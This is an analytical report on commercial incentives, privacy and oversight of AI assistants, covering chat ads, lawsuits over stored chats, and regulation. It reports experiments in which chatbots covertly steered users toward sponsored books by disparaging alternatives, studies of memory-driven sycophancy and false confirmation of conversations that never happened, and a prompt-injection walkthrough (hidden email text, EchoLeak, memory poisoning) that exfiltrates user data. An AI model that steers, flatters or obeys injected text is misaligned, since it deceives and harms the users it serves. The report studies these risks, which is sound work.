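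An assistant that knows Ruth's rent, savings and possessions can find a policy that suits her, but the same knowledge could help it estimate the most she would pay. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which summarises a 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow there, warns that an assistant may know more than the seller does about the most a buyer would pay.

Ruth could leave an assistant that works against her interest, but in the earlier invented example she lost $20 in value by switching. If she expects to stay for two years, steering that costs her less than $10 a year isn't worth leaving over. A developer with a million users like her could take up to $10 million a year from them in this way. If an import tool cut her loss to $3.20, the limit would fall to $1.60 a year. These limits apply only if Ruth notices the steering, because otherwise she has no reason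 to leave, even if she would lose nothing by switching.

### What the companies promise about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month at the time (Fortune, 2026). More expensive plans have no ads. By the end of August, annualized ad revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the ads reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

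OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see anyone's chats or memories. A separate system picks the ads, and ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

ChatGPT's ad system can, however, use saved memories and past chats if the user has memory and ad personalisation on. Turning personalisation off limits the system to the current conversation and a few basic signals, which Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* lists as general location and device type. Clicking an ad adds nothing to memory, but ChatGPT may later refer to a conversation in which the user asked about an ad.

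A language model reads the chat and selects suitable ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ads then compete in what *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a simple version, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the chance of a click. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays just enough to match the runner-up's score.

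Suppose Ruth asks for the best route from Cleveland to Columbus. A car rental company bids $2 and a moving company bids $1.50. The last column is the price per click multiplied by the winner's chance of a click. All the numbers are invented.

| What the ad system uses | Rental company's score | Moving company's score | Winner pays per click | Expected income per ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat only | $2 × 5% = 10 cents | $1.50 × 4% = 6 cents | $1.20 | 6 cents |
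| Chat and a note that Ruth is moving | $2 × 5% = 10 cents | $1.50 × 8% = 12 cents | $1.25 | 10 cents |

One note raises the expected income by two thirds without changing the answer to Ruth's question. The note is wrong, because the apartment is for her brother, but accurate notes about millions of people would make ads more valuable and often more useful. Such notes also give the developer a financial reason to collect more context.

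OpenAI's ad rules have already changed a little. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) originally said that if several advertisers were eligible, the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor too. Battelle had predicted this sort of drift in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), noting that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that a business pays for and users can talk to after clicking an ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). A month later, it announced a visual ad format for users waiting for an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

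Google shows ads above, below and sometimes inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. In January 2026 it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune. Microsoft shows ads in Copilot and keeps them separate from the answer.

Meta uses people's chats with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. When it announced this in October 2025, it promised not to use subjects such as religion, health and politics for ads. The ads stay out of the chat, but this makes it harder for users to connect an ad with the conversation that led to it.

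Developers can also earn money from merchants. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed purchases and promised that the fee wouldn't influence product results. A commission creates a more direct conflict of interest than an ad below the answer, because the developer earns it only if the user buys something. Colville warns that the developer of a dominant assistant could charge merchants excessive commissions and favour its partners.

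In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links next to conversations, so that it can act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Vice dates the promise to February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began.

### Chatbots that promote books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well an assistant can steer its users. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American eBook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others.

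| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

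Choosing at random would give 20%. The first two rows are statistically indistinguishable, so the chat format alone made little difference. The instructions made a large difference, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they followed them. One of the five models was Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's rejection of ads depends on the company's decisions, not on a limit to what its model can do.

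The chatbots did much of their persuading by making unsponsored books less appealing, either adding warnings about them or describing them in a few flat words. These tactics were the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias in the first place.

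The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the sample sizes, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labelled version in a second experiment, about two weeks after the first. But even with a 12-point reduction, people would still make sponsored choices far more often with the labelled chatbot than with a neutral one.

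It is less clear whether the steering hurt anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and a similar share of every group kept it, between 30% and 39%. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the test would miss many losses. If a chatbot steered someone from a book she valued at $6 to one she valued at $3, she would turn down the dollar either way. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book in the three persuasion groups fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, a drop of roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

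*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also cautions against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of how much the buyer benefits. The harm is easier to see with flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it. The later paper found that a simple defence worked in twelve models. The user asks for a table, in a prompt of about 30 tokens (some 20 words). But users have to know to do this, and those who don't suspect their assistant have little reason to.

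These experiments show what models do when their instructions favour a sponsor. OpenAI promises not to give ChatGPT such instructions, and an ad below a neutral answer is more like the neutral chatbot than the persuasive one. Sponsored Agents are more like the labelled persuasive chatbot, although someone who clicks an ad to talk to a business has more reason to expect a sales pitch.

### Does knowing the user make persuasion stronger?

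The book experiments can't show whether an assistant that knows a great deal about its user acts in that user's interest. The chatbots often tailored their praise to the participant, and participants chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more tailoring. But the experiments didn't control when the chatbots tailored their praise, so the chatbots may have done it most with people who were already easy to persuade. Each participant also had only one session, so the chatbots had no long history to use.

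Experiments that randomly varied the use of personal information, mostly on political questions, have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial with 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 some participants' demographic and political details and asked it to write messages tailored to them. These messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 points for untailored ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger study led by Hackenburg in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people, found that training a model to persuade and changing its instructions both increased its persuasiveness more than personalisation did.

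An earlier experiment by Salvi and other colleagues had a more worrying result. In online debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 did better than human opponents when it knew basic facts about the other person, such as age and education, but not detectably better without them.

These studies suggest that basic facts about a person add little to the persuasiveness of a message, at least in politics. We can't infer much from them about an assistant with access to someone's email. Knowing that a burglar broke into Ruth's building last month might help sell her insurance, even if knowing that she is 34 and votes Democrat would not.

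Context can also help a company decide what to sell to whom. An advertiser would rather pay to promote moving vans to people who are moving than write a slightly better message for everyone. Salvi and colleagues chose their sponsored books at random, which removed this advantage. They expect matching products to people could make steering stronger.

Opinion surveys may also poorly predict what people buy or do. According to The Commonplace (2026), a research digest, conversations with AI increased petition signing and donations in another set of trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 14,779 people, but changes in attitude didn't explain the increase.

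### Memory and flattery

An assistant can fail its user even when no advertiser is involved. It may flatter the user or agree too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. For example, if Ruth wants to withhold rent over a broken dishwasher and the assistant tells her she is right, she could go ahead and be evicted.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a user makes a model more sycophantic. Their 38 participants, all students at American colleges, used a chatbot for two weeks and asked it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without these chat histories, and measured how often the answers avoided finding any fault with the user.

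Giving the models a memory profile, a summary of what the user had said, increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Llama became more agreeable when given the user's full conversations, but also when given made-up conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the increase may therefore come from the length of the input rather than from information about the user.

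Agreement is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study done at Meta, counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model goes along with something it should have corrected or questioned. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with particular fictional users, and compared the answers with and without extra context.

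| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Short profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.5 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |

The profile had to fit the user to have much effect, so the increase didn't come from the extra text alone. The effect was also strongest when the profile came right before the message. Assistants with a memory do something similar when they add a few stored notes to the user's question.

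All 14 models became more agreeable when given the profile, but the increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. The small increase for Claude 4.6 Opus, together with the result for GPT 5.1, suggests that developers can add memory without making a model much more sycophantic. Because the users were fictional and the messages deliberately tempting, the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

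An assistant with memory may also agree falsely by pretending to remember something the user mentions that isn't in its memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this. If Ruth asks about the landlord's promise to fix the dishwasher, "which I told you about in May", a sycophantic assistant might confirm a conversation that never took place. She could then rely on that confirmation in a dispute.

### Performative power

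Competition authorities usually judge a company's power by its market share or its ability to raise prices. Neither works well for a free assistant that gives bad advice. Performative power is an alternative measure, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022. It captures how much a platform can change what its users do by changing what it shows them. For an outcome that is a single number, the definition is

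PP = max over a in A of (1/|Q|) × Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Q is a set of cases, such as searches, and the sum runs over all of them. A is a set of changes the platform could make. For each case q, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current design and zₐ(q) is the outcome after change a. E is the average over chance, and the maximum is taken at the change with the largest effect.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order of web search results affects what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that secretly rearranged their search results at random, and the researchers recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%.

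If the top result normally gets a click in 40% of searches, a 42% loss lowers that rate to about 23%. The outcome changes by 17 percentage points, so performative power is at least 0.17. It could be higher because another arrangement might have a larger effect.

The experiment was motivated by the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of how much a result's position matters, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Carovano works for Italy's competition authority, so someone at an agency that might use the method already knows about it.

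The same calculation works for the book experiments. Replacing a neutral chatbot with a persuasive one raised sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2%, so performative power in that setting was at least 0.34. This figure isn't comparable with the one for search, because clicking a link commits people to much less than choosing a book.

Performative power measures what a platform could do, and a trustworthy doctor also has a lot of it. The measure is useful here mainly because it suggests a way to test how much context matters. Researchers could run the book experiment with and without a year of each person's chats and compare the results. If the chats added only a point or two, much of the worry that context helps an assistant steer its user would go away.

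### Do competition and reputation keep developers honest?

Developers have strong reasons to keep their users' trust. In August, ChatGPT's ads were earning $1 billion a year and it had more than a billion weekly users, which is less than $1 per user a year. A Go subscriber pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, so losing one over a scandal would cost OpenAI about as much as it earns in a year from showing ads to a hundred average users. But ad income is growing fast. *Just Ask for a Table* puts it at about $100 million a year six weeks after the launch, a tenth of the August figure.

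Public criticism also led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. Anthropic uses its rejection of ads to attract customers. Outside researchers can test models for bias without waiting for users to notice it. Colville, who fears a monopoly in AI agents, accepts that the risk of abuse is lower when users can easily switch agents.

This discipline works best against failures that people can see. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious, but few people in the book experiments noticed the steering. Participants also rated all the chatbots, including the persuasive ones, as more satisfying than the search page, so a company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would have had no reason to fix the steering.

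Even visible problems may not drive many people away. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results, people rated it lower but mostly kept using it. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. The ads may be harmless, but OpenAI could have seen the same result if users hadn't noticed a problem.

Developers competing for quick votes or clicks may learn to make their assistants flatter users, though people don't always prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In conversations where the user made an unjustified moral claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In another dataset, created to study differences in values among people from five countries,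 the more agreeable answer did slightly worse.

### Duties of loyalty, disclosure and ad-free products

Hubbard proposes that AI agents doing the work of human agents should have the same fiduciary duties. These are legal duties to put the client's interests first, like those of a lawyer or estate agent. Recommending a flight at twice the price because the airline pays the developer would be a clear breach. In the United States, a user who sued could usually demand the developer's internal documents, including the instructions given to the model.

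Other cases would be harder to judge. In the book experiment, nobody could prove that a particular sponsored novel was worse for a particular reader, so a court would have to look at the assistant's instructions instead of the result, and ban the developer from favouring a sponsor at all. It would also have to decide whether a labelled ad under an honest answer breaks the duty of loyalty. That duty might not cover flattery, because it is aimed at conflicts of interest, and a sycophantic model may simply be badly made. A duty to take reasonable care would fit that problem better.

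Hubbard's alternative is to make sure users know when an agent works for a company. This would interfere less with how developers earn money, but Salvi and colleagues found that more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book after a warning. A stronger disclosure might do better, such as telling Ruth that the developer earns $30 if she buys this policy and nothing if she buys the cheaper one, but they didn't test anything that specific.

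They suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, having outsiders audit the instructions given to models, and perhaps banning some persuasive techniques. OpenAI already claims to separate ads from answers. A law could require that separation and extend it to commissions, but someone would still have to check that the company complied.

Paying for an assistant doesn't always remove ads, since ChatGPT's Go subscribers still see them. Removing ads eliminates one conflict of interest, but others can remain. An ad-free assistant could take commissions from merchants, and its developer still wants users to enjoy talking to it. Being ad-free doesn't prevent flattery either, as Claude Sonnet 4, which has no ads, was among the models that became much more agreeable when given a memory profile of the user.

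A company can also change its promise to stay ad-free. Salvi and colleagues note that the industry is experimenting with ads, although chat advertising was earlier described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". A user who has spent two years building context in an ad-free assistant would find it harder to leave if ads arrived.

Relying on paid products would also leave the risk of steering mostly with people who can't afford them. Researchers who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn ads off, but those who do get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

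## Who else can reach the stored context, and who can check how it is used?

Courts and police can obtain stored chats from a developer, and attackers can sometimes trick an assistant into leaking data from a connected account. People who want to check how a developer uses personal context have much less access. The largest outside review of ChatGPT conversations seems to have come from a copyright lawsuit, where the purpose was to find copied news articles.

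### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models. Other news organisations later joined, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, as O'Brien and Noveck report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs of users' questions and its answers to find out how often it reproduced their work.

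When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep everything it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). According to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered personal accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, so users of those two products could still delete chats permanently.

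District judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place in June. He thought it reasonable to infer that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and it no longer had to keep any chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October it still held some chats from April to September, in a system only a small legal and security team could open.

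The publishers also wanted copies of the logs. The first figure below comes from OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the next two from National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and the last from Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

| Date | Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The publishers made their first demand |
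| July 2025 | 120 million | The publishers asked the court to order a sample |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a smaller sample |
| March 2026 | 88 million more | Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over older logs |

OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million chats, with personal details removed. In October 2025 it offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, because even unrelated chats could bear on OpenAI's defence that it had made fair use of the articles. OpenAI appealed, and its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) describes the order as one of the largest transfers of private information a US district court has ever required.

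Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Both judges relied on the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that limits what the publishers can do with the chats. Stein also said the chats differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given the chats to OpenAI.

The 20 million conversations in the sample are a tiny part of the tens of billions that OpenAI stores, but heavy users were quite likely to have at least one chat included. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. If there were 20 billion chats to draw from, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, and someone with 1,000 chats had a 63% chance that at least one was selected (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A single chat reveals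 much less than a whole account, but a detailed story in it can identify the user even without a name.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by the publishers. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. The March order covers two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. OpenAI must again remove identifying details to protect users' privacy, according to the order's text as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases.

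In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't search its logs, although it already had tools to do so. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after Wang's order, so it had to replace more than a million in the sample. OpenAI accuses the Times of using aggressive tactics and invading users' privacy. By early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright dispute, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The court has thus ordered OpenAI to produce up to 108 million conversations before deciding whether it infringed copyright.

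### What police and governments ask for

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's half-yearly reports count the demands each company receives from governments. Content demands are for what users typed or uploaded and the replies they got, while non-content demands are for account details, such as names and payment information.

| Developer and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
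|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Demands for OpenAI users' content rose elevenfold in 18 months but are still rare. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed content from 84 accounts, when it had hundreds of millions of users. It provided data in response to 62 of the 75 content demands, or 83%. OpenAI reports US national security demands only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for the same period.

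These figures leave out civil lawsuits, so they don't include the 20 million chats in the Times case. OpenAI has a separate procedure for civil subpoenas and promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where the law allows (OpenAI (2026)). It also doesn't break the figures down by type of content, so outsiders can't tell how often police have obtained saved memories or data from connected apps. A police demand affects far fewer people than the copyright sample did, but it can cover one person's whole account.

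### Are chats with an assistant privileged?

In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication with a lawyer, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. If Ruth asks an assistant how strong her case against her landlord is, the landlord's lawyer may want to read the answer. Trial courts have disagreed about whether such chats are protected.

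In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a criminal defendant's chats with Claude. FBI agents searching Bradley Heppner's home had seized about 31 documents recording the chats, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). The government argued that the chats weren't with a lawyer, weren't confidential and hadn't been made on a lawyer's instructions. Rakoff agreed, but said that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as something like a trained professional assisting the lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats that comment as the notable part of the opinion and compares Heppner's chats to a Google search.

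A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It treated a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI tools as protected work product. Using AI hadn't made her opponent more likely to obtain the material, according to Mondaq's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications With Gen AI Tool*. Gil (2026) reports in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* that a Texas court has also found ChatGPT consultations privileged in a commercial dispute.

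The disagreement is partly about whether an assistant is more like a person or a word processor. Telling a stranger about a legal problem can destroy confidentiality, while typing notes about it doesn't. McCormack and Klapper argued in April 2026 that an assistant isn't a conversation partner and that *Heppner* was wrong. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling. Critics of the ruling can point out that people don't lose the privilege by emailing their lawyer through Gmail, even though Google stores the message, but in that case the message is going to a lawyer.

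If Ruth represents herself, *Warner* suggests that her chats might be safe, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Storing the chats on her own computer wouldn't necessarily protect them. The FBI found Heppner's chats at his home, so it didn't need to get them from Anthropic.

### How a web page or email can make an assistant leak data

A language model receives all its input as text, and it can treat text written by an attacker as an instruction from the user. This is called prompt injection. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden instructions to find her bank details and include them in a web link. If the assistant follows the instructions and her browser loads the link, the attacker gets the details. The attack requires an assistant with access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out,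 as an assistant connected to email and the web has.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden text, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and the hidden text could make it leak material from those documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers who had been harmed.

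Memory can make such an attack last longer. Loomba and Leong warn that attackers have an incentive to manipulate what an assistant stores, for example by hiding an instruction in a document or web page. If the assistant saves the instruction as a note about Ruth, deleting the original email won't remove it. Developers can reduce the danger by making the assistant ask for permission before it sends anything, but frequent requests mean it saves the user less work.

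Some people can read chats without a legal order or a cyberattack. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court hasn't established whether this is true.

### What concentration changes

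Concentration mainly makes the worst breaches larger. Suppose 100 developers each have a million users and a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes all of them. On average, 2 million people a year have their data exposed. If one developer has all 100 million users and the same 2% chance, the average is still 2 million, but all 100 million people are exposed at once, about every 50 years. If the larger company's better security reduces the chance to 0.5%, the average falls to 500,000. These numbers are invented, and a bigger store of data would also attract more determined attackers.

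One person faces a similar trade-off. If four companies separately hold Ruth's email, chats, files and shopping history, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 8%. If one company holds them all, the chance is 2%, but everything leaks together. A thief with her lease, bank emails and travel dates could do much more harm than one with a list of her purchases.

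Connectors weaken the protection that comes from keeping data with separate companies. In August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys that linked Drift, a sales chatbot, to its customers' Salesforce databases. The attackers hadn't broken into Salesforce itself, but Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

A court order also affects more people when one company holds most of the chats. Wang's preservation order suspended the deletion of chats for users worldwide who had no part in the lawsuit. If 50 assistants had equal shares of the market, the publishers would have needed many more lawsuits to get the same result.

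But a large company can also afford to resist demands for user data. The publishers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in their effort to get OpenAI's data, and OpenAI got the sample cut from 120 million chats to 20 million. A small developer might have given in much earlier. Microsoft needs a legal department to review every government demand and to require a warrant or its local equivalent before it hands over content.

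OpenAI was protecting itself as well as its users, because the logs could help the publishers prove their case. According to OpenAI, Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. Users can't count on a developer to fight for their privacy when it has less to lose by handing over their conversations.

### Testing answers that differ by user

The easiest way to test an assistant is to ask it questions from a new account, but the answers may differ from those a long-time user gets because a new account has no memories or connected email. An assistant could treat new users fairly and still recommend worse insurance to people whose email shows that they rarely compare prices.

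Researchers can instead give test accounts an invented history, as they did to see who gets ads in ChatGPT. This lets them create two accounts that differ only in income, but inventing ten years of believable email is harder.

Checking whether an assistant treats groups of users differently can take many answers. Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsored insurer to 20% of poorer users and 25% of richer ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers for each group. The auditor would have to collect them from many accounts, because an assistant asked repeatedly from the same account might remember the earlier questions. But developers look for large groups of fake accounts, because criminals use them too. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic (2026)), and a researcher's test accounts could easily end up among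 them.

Researchers can also ask users to donate data, as in the study of sycophancy that used students' chats. Donated histories are more realistic than invented ones, but volunteers may differ from other users, and their chats contain information about people who never agreed to take part. A transcript also doesn't show which stored notes influenced an answer. Dorri and Zwick propose giving users the same access to the record that the company has, which would make donated data more useful.

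A developer can also let vetted researchers study its real users. In the best-known example, from social media, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta before the 2020 US election to switch some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order for three months. People saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes barely changed. Meta controlled the data and much of the work, and the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called this "independence by permission". A developer of an assistant could run a similar experiment by turning off memory for randomly chosen users and letting outsiders compare the answers. No developer appears to have done this with a commercial product.

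The Times case shows how hard it can be to inspect a company's data on the company's terms. OpenAI first let the publishers examine its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI says that a setup change the publishers requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. National Law Review notes that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. Auditors would have the same problem if they could only ask a developer to run searches for them.

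Even the 20 million chats would be of limited use for checking how assistants use personal context. The chats were chosen at random and have no identifying details, so a researcher usually couldn't connect an answer with the information the assistant already had about that user. Removing more information protects people better but makes such an audit harder. Developers might avoid some of this conflict by letting auditors run their own programs inside the developers' systems and take away only statistics.

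No one appears to have published an independent audit that tests a commercial assistant with months of real users' chats and connected email. Until someone does, outsiders can't say much about how personal context changes the answers people get in practice.

### What existing law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most useful rules for outside researchers, but they apply only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These services have to assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data.

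It isn't obvious how this applies to an assistant. A feature that searches the web looks like a search engine, but an answer based on Ruth's email doesn't, so designating the search feature might leave out much of the use of personal context. The DSA reports that developers publish have little to do with whether memory changes the advice people get. OpenAI's cites duties to report on content moderation (OpenAI). Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, and describes blocking illegal web addresses and acting against accounts that break the rules.

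The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover tricking someone out of her savings, but almost certainly not steering her to a slightly worse novel. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the voluntary code of practice for these duties lists harmful manipulation as one of them. The Commission can demand information and evaluate models itself. But these duties focus on the model, and much of the personalisation comes from notes that other software adds to the model's input. An evaluator who tests the model without those notes could miss manipulation that depends on them.

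California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal with catastrophes. California's law covers risks such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report certain incidents. An assistant whose biased advice cost each of a hundred million people $5 a year would do $500 million of damage annually, but this harm wouldn't fit the definition. A leak of users' chats wouldn't normally count either, although data breach laws would apply.

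Privacy law comes closer to covering how personal context is used. Loomba and Leong explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal information accurate and gives people a right to have it corrected, and that California's law gives a similar right. If Ruth lived in California, she could have the note about her move to Columbus corrected. But these rights cover only her own data, and to find out whether the assistant gives worse recommendations to people like her, she would have to compare her answers with other people's.

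### Would fewer companies be easier to supervise?

A regulator that oversees five developers can learn how each one works, inspect them all and notice when one behaves differently from the rest. With 200 developers, it would have to inspect only a few and trust the others to follow the rules.

A large developer can also see patterns that a small one would miss. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China and used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert political campaign, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*. An account that makes political cartoons looks harmless by itself but suspicious alongside 49 others making similar ones. If the same people had spread their accounts over ten assistants, each developer might have seen only five.

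A company with most of the users does have an advantage in detecting misuse, but much detection doesn't depend on that. Of the 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 84% came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A small developer can use the same method if it has access to the fingerprints. Developers could also share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud.

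Detection on this scale also leads to bans of innocent people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the same period and overturned about 42,000 of those bans (11%). Since most banned users didn't appeal, this doesn't show how many bans were mistaken. A ban does more harm to someone whose work and family details are stored in only one assistant than to someone who can move to another.

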